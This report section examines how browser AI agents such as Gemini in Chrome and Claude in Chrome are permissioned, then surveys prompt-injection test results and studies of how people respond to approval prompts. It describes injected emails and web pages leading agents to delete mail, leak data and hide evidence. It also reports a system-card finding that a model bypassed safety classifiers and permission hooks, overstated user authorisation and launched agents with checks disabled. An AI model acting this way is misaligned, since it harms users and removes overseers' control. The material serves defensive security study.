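| `GeminiSettings`, or the separate Gemini app setting | Organisation | All of Gemini in Chrome | Other companies' agents |

Removing a site's sign-in permission doesn't end a session, so a user who wants to keep the agent out of an account also has to sign out of it. Google gives organisations a list for blocking sites, but its help page doesn't describe one for ordinary users.

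An organisation can also use `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` to specify sites where auto browse may work. This would suit a company that wants to use the agent on two supplier portals without listing every other site. These settings usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, so they are unreliable for stopping an agent in an emergency. The employee has to stop the task instead.

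In May 2026, auto browse was not available to managed users, whose account or browser an organisation controls. By August, Berschadski was describing how employees use it and which protections Chrome's business version offers. One is data loss prevention, which can block attempts to send sensitive company data to public AI models. Another applies an employee's access restrictions to the agent, so it can't open or export data the employee isn't authorised to use.

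The access restrictions don't prevent an agent from misusing the employee's own authority. If a finance employee is allowed to pay invoices, the restrictions let the agent pay a fraudulent one, and the critic or the employee has to stop the payment.

### A proposal for permissions inside the browser

Google's engineers are also working on limits for agents that control Chrome from outside, through the automation protocol WebDriver BiDi. These agents can currently get very broad access, and it is usually their developers who set the limits. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) describes a proposed prototype in which an agent starts with restricted permissions and must request more. The user or the browser could let the agent read a shop's pages but not click or type there, and could withdraw the permission during a task.

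Because the browser would enforce these permissions, they would still apply if the agent's own safeguards failed. They would also let the user decide whether the agent can only read a site or also act on it, a distinction auto browse leaves to a model. Google has not announced a release date or decided what the permission prompts would look like. The permissions would also be coarse. Once the user allows clicking on a site, the browser might not distinguish a next-page button from one that deletes data.

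## How Claude in Chrome uses site permissions and approval modes

Claude in Chrome, an extension formerly called Claude for Chrome, gives users more control over which websites the agent can use than Google's auto browse, where a model selects the sites for a task. Users can grant access site by site and choose how often the agent stops to ask for approval. The extension runs in the user's own Chrome browser, so it can use the sessions open there. Subscribers to any paid Claude plan can start a task from the extension's side panel, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or Claude Cowork (its agent for more general work).

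### Three approval modes

A menu in the chat box offers three modes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes.

| Mode | What checks an action | When Claude asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user | Before each action, or once for a whole plan |
| Automatically approve | Software | When the software flags a risk, or when the action always needs permission |
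| Skip all approvals | Nothing | In general, never |

"Manually approve" works differently in the extension's two side panels. In the older "classic" panel, Claude first writes a plan listing the websites it will use and what it will do there. Once the user clicks "Approve plan", Claude works without asking about each click, though it still needs permission to depart from the plan or take a sensitive step such as downloading a file. The newer panel runs as a Cowork session and has no plan. Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once, allow all actions on that website, or refuse. Someone who switches to the newer panel may therefore have to give a dozen approvals per task instead of one, even in the same mode.

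Under "Automatically approve", one classifier checks what Claude reads for planted instructions and another checks each action before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking about every step. This fallback is sensible because repeated blocks suggest either an attack or a classifier that is misjudging the task.

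The action check can read the latest screenshot, whereas Google's critic does not read web pages. This lets the check recognise a button labelled "Place order", but it also exposes the check to text on a hostile page. Anthropic may keep a copy of the screenshot with its record of the check.

The protection that remains under "Skip all approvals" is less clear. Anthropic's guide says that in this mode Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions automatically, but it also lists actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode. Those actions are presumably exceptions, in which case the model has to recognise them itself, with no second program to catch a mistake.

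### The default depends on where the task starts

Anthropic names a default approval mode for only one version of the product.

| Where the user works | Default |
|---|---|
| Cowork side panel | "Automatically approve" |
| Classic side panel | No default mode in the current guide |
| Claude Code | No default mode in the current guide |
| Chats in the Claude Desktop app | The connection to Chrome is off until the user turns it on for that conversation |

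The first row covers most subscribers, because the side panel now runs as a Cowork session on all paid plans except Enterprise, where the organisation must enable it first. Users can switch back to the classic panel from a menu, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

The Cowork panel also keeps the last mode chosen. Someone who picks "Skip all approvals" for a harmless task will still be in that mode for the next one, which might involve their mailbox.

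Anthropic was more cautious when it launched the extension as a pilot in August 2025. The default then required much more from the user, and Anthropic did not recommend the "autonomous mode" that let the extension act alone, as Willison (2025) noted at the time in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*.

### What a site permission covers

When Claude asks for access to a website, the user can allow one action, always allow actions on that site, or decline. "Always allow" doesn't cover downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information, or granting authorisations. In the extension's settings, the user can see which sites have standing approval, revoke that approval, and view a history of permissions. Revoking approval doesn't sign the user out of the website.

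Anthropic blocks some websites, including adult sites and known sources of pirated content, whatever the user chooses. It acknowledges that it has probably missed some. Anthropic also blocked financial sites during the pilot, according to *Piloting Claude in Chrome*. Claude now asks for permission before opening a financial site, although Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts.

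Other rules concern the action and apply on every site and in every mode:

| Rule | Actions |
|---|---|
| Claude needs the user's explicit permission | Entering potentially sensitive information, granting authorisations, changing permission settings, permanently deleting files or messages |
| Claude must not do it | Buying things, trading investments, creating accounts, handling card or identity data, changing system files, following instructions found in emails or web pages |

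Permanent deletion has moved between these two groups. An August 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited it, but the November copy allows it with explicit permission. This makes the agent more useful for clearing out a mailbox, but preventing an accidental or malicious deletion may now depend on the user noticing it in a prompt.

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about purchases. The permissions guide prohibits them, but Anthropic's Chrome Web Store listing gives a purchase as an example of an action Claude asks about first, and its safety page holds users responsible for purchases made on their behalf. Someone ordering coffee should expect to press "Place order" themselves, but shouldn't assume the agent can't press it. Anthropic doesn't say which prohibitions a separate program enforces and which depend on the model's training.

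### From deciding on actions to setting limits

Suppose finding the decaf and putting two bags in the cart takes 12 actions, and the shop then needs a delivery address. Under "Manually approve" in the Cowork panel, the user could get 13 questions and could stop any individual action. Under "Automatically approve", the user might get only the question about the address.

The user now makes their other decisions before the task starts, including which websites to allow, which accounts to stay signed in to, how narrowly to word the request, and which mode to use. The Chrome Web Store listing describes this way of working as "Review Claude's approach once, then let it run."

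Users who set limits in advance can do so calmly, before the agent has read anything hostile, and don't have to answer a stream of prompts that people soon stop reading. Some limits also hold regardless of what the agent reads. For example, Anthropic recommends using a separate Chrome profile that isn't signed in to sensitive accounts, so the agent has no bank session to misuse.

But, as with ChatGPT's website permissions, a limit has to cover actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. The user can't anticipate every harmful action the agent might take on a permitted site, including some they would have recognised as harmful if asked to approve them.

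Automatic approval also makes the user a weaker check on the software, because they see only the actions that always need permission and those the software flags as suspicious. Under manual approval, the user can also catch harmful actions that a classifier would miss.

The choice between manual and automatic approval matters most when the user isn't watching. Claude in Chrome can run scheduled tasks and keep working in the background while the user is in other tabs, and it sends a notification when it needs permission. Under manual approval, a daily task would wait at its first action until someone responded. Automatic approval makes such tasks practical, but the software is then the only check on most of their steps. For work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises people to supervise closely or consider switching back to manual approval.

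Signing in can still require a person in any mode. An optional connection to the password manager 1Password, in beta on macOS, asks the user to approve each login with a biometric check, then fills in the password without showing it to Claude.

### What an organisation can switch off

Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can turn the extension off for everyone. It is on by default, except in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In those organisations an owner has to turn it on, and even then Claude can't open any website until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default.

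Owners can also list permitted and blocked sites, and these lists override an employee's own permissions. Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of permitted sites and adding to it later. The lists also apply to the browser built into Anthropic's desktop app for Cowork. If an employee types a blocked address there, the page still loads, but Claude's tools don't work on it. A company can therefore block Claude from its payroll website without blocking the payroll staff.

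However, turning off Claude in Chrome leaves the built-in browser available, and that browser is on by default on Enterprise plans. A company that wants no browser agent has to turn off each one separately.

### The August 2025 attack tests

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension with 123 cases representing 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. No whole number of cases out of 123 gives 11.2%, so Anthropic may have run some cases more than once. In one successful attack without the safeguards, a malicious email led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking for confirmation. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

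Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode. The extension still had some protection for highly sensitive actions, but no user approved each step. The 11.2% therefore measures how often an attack got past the model and the automated safeguards. If a user had reviewed each step, the rate would have fallen in proportion to the share of harmful actions they refused.

Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and doubted users' judgement, as he later did with Atlas. Failure rates have since fallen a long way, which answers much of the first criticism. His doubt about users is harder to answer with these tests because they don't measure users' decisions. By making automatic approval the default, Anthropic partly accepts his point, since users then have fewer of those decisions to make.

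### An attacker that adapts

In November 2025, Anthropic published results from a different test, in which the attacker was an adaptive program. It tried and combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. This is harder to withstand than a fixed list of attacks because the program can change its approach after a failure. Developers can also train a model to resist a fixed list without making it much safer against other attacks.

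The test compared four models under the same conditions:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Improving the safeguards reduced the attack success rate much more than upgrading the model. Moving from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 with the original safeguards reduced it from 10.7% to 7.6%, while keeping Sonnet 4 and improving the safeguards reduced it to 2.0%. These results are comparable because the attacker was the same. The difference between August's 11.2% and November's 1.4% is not a fair measure of progress, because the attackers and the test environments had both changed.

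Anthropic cautioned that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk. It also wrote that human experts consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, so a low rate against this program doesn't show that the rate would be low against a skilled person.

### Attempts and scenarios

According to VentureBeat, in 2026 professional human testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training, with ten tries in each. Anthropic reported a per-attempt rate, which is the share of all 1,290 tries that succeeded, and a per-scenario rate, which is the share of environments in which at least one try succeeded.

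The per-attempt and per-scenario success rates can differ by a factor of ten. A single success would be 0.08% of attempts but 0.8% of scenarios. VentureBeat's headline gave a rate of 31% before the safeguards engaged. If this is a per-scenario rate, the testers succeeded in about 40 scenarios. The per-attempt rate could then be anywhere from 3%, if they succeeded once in each of those scenarios, to 31%, if they succeeded ten times in each.

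Anthropic's safety page gives a rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with its current safeguards. The page says this figure comes from internal testing that combines known attack techniques, which sounds more like November's automated attacker than the human testers. It doesn't give the number of attempts.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. The matching count suggests that these were the same environments used for Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection, including in browsers, among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over the earlier model. In a general prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

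A result of zero in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also choose their methods, so real attacks won't resemble a random sample for long.

AI Toolbox's *Claude for Chrome* quotes Anthropic as reporting that, with safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, while 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. These rates also exclude attempts in which Claude never opened the page with the planted text, so they measure how often attacks succeed once they reach the model. A user who visits only a few trusted websites therefore faces a lower overall risk than one who sends the agent to many sites across the web.

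Later results are less specific to the extension. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of planted instructions. The next versions followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The extension works with every public Claude model, so the risk depends partly on which one the user chooses, and the 0.08% for Opus 4.8 may not apply to the others.

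### What a low rate means after many attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The following table is a hypothetical example. It uses two of Anthropic's rates and assumes that every attempt reaches the model and is independent of the others.

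| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Almost 100% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |

At a 1.4% success rate, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts, compared with about 870 attempts at 0.08%. The lower rate makes an attack much harder, especially if the safeguards or the user detect the failures, but it doesn't stop someone who can easily plant text on thousands of pages.

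The assumption that attack attempts are independent can be far off, as a test of an older model shows. Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, not specifically a browser, while an attacker repeatedly tried to mislead it. VentureBeat reports that without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after eight attempts, but in the test it took 200 to reach 78.6%. Some targets were apparently much easier to attack successfully than others, so repeating an attack on a difficult target did little to improve the attacker's chances. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success still reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

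If 10,000 people's agents each encountered one attack that succeeded 0.08% of the time, an average of eight attacks would succeed. As with missed confirmation requests, correlation between the failures would change how they cluster but not their average number.

### A prompt depends on the software behind it

These tests cover attacks through the text the model reads, but an attacker can also target the extension's own code. In 2026, researchers reported flaws that could make Claude start working without the user's permission. According to Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome*, which cites The Hacker News, Anthropic had not patched one of them in mid-July. Users with approvals turned on would still have seen a confirmation screen, Travis Media adds, so the danger was greatest for people who had chosen not to be asked.

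A confirmation works only if the software pauses the action, describes it accurately, accepts an answer only from the user, and then performs the action it described. If a flaw breaks any of these steps, the user can read every prompt carefully and still lose control of the account. A model that resists prompt injection may not help either, because a request that arrives through the extension can look like an ordinary instruction from the user.

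The model can also get around a check when no attacker is involved. In its September system card, Anthropic reports that while monitoring internal use, it found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, code meant to check an action before it runs. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic doesn't link them to the Chrome extension, but they are a reason to enforce permissions in code that the model can't change or bypass.

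If the extension's permission prompts fail, limits outside it still apply, such as a separate Chrome profile that has never been signed in to the user's bank.

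## What browser warnings and app permissions show about asking users

A confirmation protects the user only if the user notices it, understands it and refuses when something is wrong. Phones and browsers showed permission requests long before agents did, and researchers have measured how people respond at each step. Some of the studies are more than ten years old, but they measure people's attention, which changes more slowly than software.

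### Few people read Android's permission lists

In 2011, an Android phone listed an app's permissions just before installing it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Google did not review the apps in its store, so this check depended on the user reading the list. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether users read it.

Researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop. The interviewees thought the study was about how people choose apps. Each installed a coupon app on their own phone while thinking aloud, and the researchers then asked what had been on the page they had just clicked through. Of the 24 people in this part of the study, four had looked at the permissions. Ten hadn't looked but knew the page listed them, and three of those ten said they used to read the list but had stopped. The other ten didn't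 know the page listed permissions at all. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, close to the proportion in the interviews.

The survey included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only eight of 302 people got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half the answers included at least one correct option. But the 25 interviewees also did badly on a simpler question, whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Four of the 25 had chosen an app that could do this, and three of those four said it couldn't.

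In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have turned down an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 interviewees could describe a specific time they had done so. Two of those five could explain few or none of the permissions on their own phones, so people sometimes refuse a request without understanding it. Only two interviewees had noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

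### From installation to the time of use

Android's designers put the list of permissions at installation because they feared that people who saw too many prompts would start to click "OK" on all of them. Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed this list too. They also pointed out that a person installing an app can't tell which features need which permissions.

Android apps later began to ask for permission at the time of use. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that a "just-in-time" request appears when the app tries to use something, such as the microphone. The reason for the request is obvious if the user has just pressed a record button, but a new app may present several requests in a row.

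Giving an agent permission to use a site is like accepting the list of permissions Android used to show before installing an app, because the user agrees before knowing what the agent will do. Confirming an order is more like answering a just-in-time request, which appears when the permission is needed. But asking at the time of use gives the user context only if the user wanted the action that triggered the request. For example, a website can ask to send notifications as soon as a visitor arrives, when the visitor has no more context than someone installing an app.

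### Most browser warnings worked

Akhawe and Felt, who was by then at Google, did a much larger study of browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (2013) used pseudonymous usage data from Chrome and Firefox to observe 25,405,944 warnings. Each time, software had detected a possible danger and shown a full-page warning, and a person decided whether to continue. A malware warning means the site may infect the computer, a phishing warning means it may be a fake built to steal passwords, and a certificate warning means the browser can't verify the site's identity.

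| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

(The Firefox certificate figure comes from a pre-release version and a much smaller sample.)

Security experts had widely believed that users ignore warnings, largely because most participants in laboratory studies clicked through them. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In everyday use, most people did not continue past five of the six warnings studied. Chrome users continued past 82% of certificate warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate, whereas people who ignored every warning would have continued at the same high rate for both.

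The sceptics still have a point, because people mostly ignored the most common warning, Chrome's certificate warning. It made up about two-thirds of the total, so people continued past roughly half of all the warnings in the study. Many of those decisions may have been sensible, because people have good reason to stop believing a warning that is often a false alarm. Certificate warnings often come from badly configured websites, whereas the malware and phishing warnings were almost always right.

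Part of the gap between the two browsers arises because Firefox by default saved a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back at one faulty site and continues to another nine times. That person would have continued past 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Approval rates for agents have the same problem, because once a user clicks "always allow", later approvals are no longer counted.

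A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. When Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

### Attention falls within three weeks

Habituation is paying less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. To measure it outside a laboratory, Vance and colleagues had 102 students install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for 15 weekdays, using a small app store that the researchers secretly ran. The students learned that four permissions were unacceptable, including charging purchases to their credit card and deleting their photos, and passed a quiz on them. The store then listed each app's permissions before installation. About a third of the apps asked for an unacceptable permission, and the store recorded whether the student rejected them.

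Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For the other students, the store varied the warning among 16 designs, half of them animated, and their rejection rate fell less, from 87% to 76%.

At the end, the students still rated the four permissions as very concerning, so they had not simply forgotten the rules. They had seen an average of about 71 warnings each. An agent that asks 13 questions per task, as Claude might for a coffee order under manual approval, would reach that number in six tasks. A day without warnings restored some of the students' attention, but not enough to stop the overall decline.

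Changing the appearance helped a good deal, although by the end users still let through almost a quarter of the risky apps. With agents, changing how confirmations look could also make it harder for users to recognise a fake one on a hostile page, because genuine ones would look different every time.

### What happened when Chrome asked more quietly

Another way to limit habituation is to interrupt people less. Google tried this with websites' requests to send notifications, which made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts in March 2020. In *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues analysed more than 800 million responses. The table gives the average for each user.

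| Response to the request | Desktop | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed it | 12% | 23% |
| Blocked it | 15% | 54% |
| Closed it without choosing | 37% | 19% |
| Ignored it | 36% | 3% |

Android users both allowed and blocked more requests than desktop users. Much of the difference is probably because the prompt stopped Android users from using the page until they dealt with it, while desktop users could keep browsing. People also visit different websites on their phones. Bilogrevic and colleagues suspect that some Android users chose an answer they didn't want just to get to the page.

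Google then designed quieter versions of the prompt, such as a small crossed-out bell in the address bar. Notifications stayed off unless the user clicked it. When Google tested these designs on every notification request in a beta version of Chrome, the share of requests that users allowed fell by 79% to 98%. Evidently many people who would have said yes either missed the quiet prompt or ignored it.

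Google therefore had Chrome use the quiet prompt in only two cases: on websites that most visitors had blocked, and for users who had blocked three requests in a row. In a test with more than 40 million users, half of whom had the new system, the average share of requests that Android users blocked fell from 56.1% to 38.5%, while the share they allowed fell only from 20.1% to 19.1%. On desktop, blocking fell from 14.5% to 11.5% and allowing from 10% to 9.8%. The change spared many users a decision, and websites lost few subscribers.

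Chrome later replaced the three-in-a-row rule with a model that predicts whether the user will refuse. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that users allowed only about 1% of the requests that the model quietened. That figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because people can't allow a request they haven't seen. Of 13,109 users who answered a survey just after a quiet prompt appeared, 51% hadn't noticed it. When the researchers asked some of them about the request, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow it. The researchers suggest that people's intentions differ from their behaviour, but the gap between 25% and 1% could also arise because the prompt is hard to notice.

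Even so, 84% of survey respondents found the feature at least moderately helpful, while 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it, most often because they wanted more control. Only 1.3% of the people invited took the survey, so respondents may not be typical users.

### Defaults, hidden switches and forgotten permissions

Firefox's certificate warning provides some evidence that users tend to keep defaults. Its last dialog had a box, already ticked, that made the browser remember the exception permanently. Users unticked it 21.3% of the time. Akhawe and Felt reasonably take this as a sign that some people were paying attention, but users still kept the default nearly four times in five, with the box right in front of them. The setting that turns off an agent's capability is usually several menus away, so even fewer people will probably change it. For most users, the company's default will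 decide whether the capability is on.

People also have trouble finding controls. Harbach and colleagues asked users what they would try first if they wanted to allow a request that Chrome had quietened. The users chose from a list of possible actions while the control was visible in the address bar, but only 40% picked something that would have helped, and 32% said they didn't know. Although the question was about turning something on, someone who wants to turn an agent off also has to work out where the control is.

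Even people who could find a control may not return to it. In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would remove notification permission from websites that send many notifications to users who rarely respond. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that users interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications. Some of the rest are presumably still useful, since people can read a notification without clicking it. Chrome tells users when it removes a permission, and they can restore it or turn off automatic removal. In Google's tests, the removals greatly reduced the number of notifications but hardly changed the number of clicks.

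By August 2026, Google had cut notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day that year, according to *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026). Automatic removal of permissions was one cause, but Google had also limited how many messages disruptive websites could send and added an "unsubscribe" button to notifications, so that people could withdraw permission as soon as one annoyed them. Neither Agarwal nor Buonomo and colleagues report how many people used that button or restored a permission that Chrome had removed. The results therefore support having software remove old permissions, but they don't show how often people do it themselves.

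According to Google, Chrome also lets users grant some permissions for one time only, so they don't have to remember to revoke them. Android Authority (2026) reported in July that Chrome 155 would stop notification requests on Android from taking over the screen and make them disappear if ignored. Google's *Lighter notification prompts on Android* explains that users who don't answer can still subscribe later through the site's controls.

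### Design principles for agents

Agents should ask for confirmation only before consequential actions. In a study by Vance and colleagues, students heeded warnings less often as they saw more of them, even though they cared about the risks. Chrome users clicked past the most common certificate error fastest. About half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. If an agent asks about every search and every change to the cart, the user will be less attentive when it asks about the payment.

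A prompt should itself show the facts a user needs to decide. People clicked the "Help me understand" button on Chrome's certificate warning 1.6% of the time. Firefox put the details of the error in a later dialog, and by then the type of error made little difference to whether people continued. A confirmation for the coffee order should therefore show the items, the total and the address without requiring another click.

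An approval prompt should also describe specifically what will happen. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". When Felt and colleagues asked people what this permission allowed, 32% thought the app could charge their credit card and 35% chose phone calls. Felt and colleagues recommend that warnings state the risk instead of the technical resource. "Charge $27 to your saved card" does this, while "Allow this site to make changes" doesn't specify the changes.

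A second "Are you sure?" prompt is unlikely to help much. Bypassing a malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, but Chrome users bypassed the warning more often. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the last step of a certificate warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through whatever steps remain, although they did not design their study to test this.

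The timing of a prompt also matters. Bilogrevic and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people made twice as many errors when interrupted during a task rather than between tasks. An agent can't always detect what its user is doing, but it can collect its minor questions and ask them together when the cart is ready.

Finally, access should end even if the user forgets to turn it off. Most people kept Firefox's default, and many couldn't find Chrome's control, so a permission with no end date will often last longer than the user needs it. An agent's access to a shop could expire after the task or after a month without use, and the agent could display an off switch while it works. However, how recently a permission was used is a weaker guide to its safety for agents than for notifications, because a user may rely every day on an agent that has far more access than it needs.

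### Where the comparison breaks down

When Chrome's model predicts that a user will refuse notifications, Chrome shows a quieter prompt and leaves notifications off. If the prediction is wrong, the user misses some notifications and can turn them on later. Automatic approval lets an agent act because software predicts that the user would say yes, and if that prediction is wrong, the agent may already have sent money. So although 84% of users found quieter prompts helpful, this is poor evidence that they would want software to approve an agent's actions for them. Users can also ignore a notification request and carry on browsing, but if they ignore an agent's request for confirmation, the task won't finish, which gives them a reason to approve the action.

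An agent's confirmation prompt can be easier to understand than an app permission. Few people know what "read phone state and identity" allows an app to do, but almost anyone can see that twenty bags of coffee is too many. People may therefore understand a clear confirmation better than the very low scores on Felt and colleagues' quiz suggest. But this depends on the prompt being accurate. A browser writes its own malware warning, while an agent may have to rely on a website's description of what a button or tool does.

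Browser and app warnings differ from an agent's confirmation prompts mainly in how often the user should say no. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so almost everyone who continued was taking a real risk. In the students' app store, about one warning in three was for a risky app. But most of an agent's prompts are for things the user asked it to do. If one proposed order in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of the orders and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from usage data like Chrome's. To find out whether people catch an agent's mistakes, researchers have to know which actions are wrong and count how many of the wrong ones people approve.

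## How well people supervise and approve agents' actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people approve an agent's request when they should refuse it. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers had planted these violations, so they could count exactly how many the volunteers approved. The study used simulated scenarios involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with no browser or real accounts.

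### How a permitted step completes a forbidden sequence

In one scenario, the user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name is unremarkable. But approving it gives the auditor the raw data that the user wanted to withhold.

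Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps, whereas a payment to a forbidden recipient is visible in the request itself. Browser agents could have the same problem. If an agent pastes a customer's full order history into a message and then asks "Send this message to the shop?", the customer can't tell from the question what the message discloses.

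Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
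| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original instruction, names the exact file and recipient, and describes their combined effect in plain words. In the invoice case, the effect is that the attachment, which came from raw invoice rows, would go to the auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the instruction.

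Both prompts in the last two rows contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether organising the evidence helps. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced approvals of unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger probably helps, but with only 20 people per version, the researchers can't rule out that it makes no difference.

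Showing people the evidence at all led to a bigger improvement. Adding the inputs, instructions and log to a bare description reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. It also more than doubled the time per decision, so an agent could hardly show this much before every click.

Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The ledger made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either version. The numbers are small, but these are the cases where reviewers most need help. Half of all the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert that users of a reliable agent don't have.

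The ledger also depends on the program that supplies its evidence. In a separate test without people, this program detected 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one, the reviewer may get a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

### Few people notice a compromised agent

Hossain's volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, but someone using an agent at work is mainly trying to finish the work. To study people in that situation, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary tasks without telling them they were in a security test. Each person did three of nine simulated tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. The tasks included choosing a job candidate and answering email. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking. In the email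 task, the agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes. The rate was 8.6% among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, and 20.0% among those who had seen a small warning beside every response. Even among people shown a dialog that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious, it was only 25.0%.

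The dialog helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, the rate rose from 9.8% with the initial warning to 50% with the dialog. In a travel task, where the agent had inflated one company's price to steer the user towards another, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, presumably because people would have had to look up the real price. People face the same difficulty when an agent shops for them. A confirmation that takes the price directly from the shop's checkout page would probably help more than a general warning.

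The comparison between the three warnings is uncertain. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Every task also contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would have suspected an agent that was working properly. The dialog may, in part, have made people more likely to answer that something was wrong.

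Technical expertise did not appear to help people notice attacks. With the initial warning, IT specialists noticed 6.8% of attacks and other users noticed 9.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants who missed an attack also said the warnings had made them feel safer, because they saw the warnings as a sign of a well-run system.

### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

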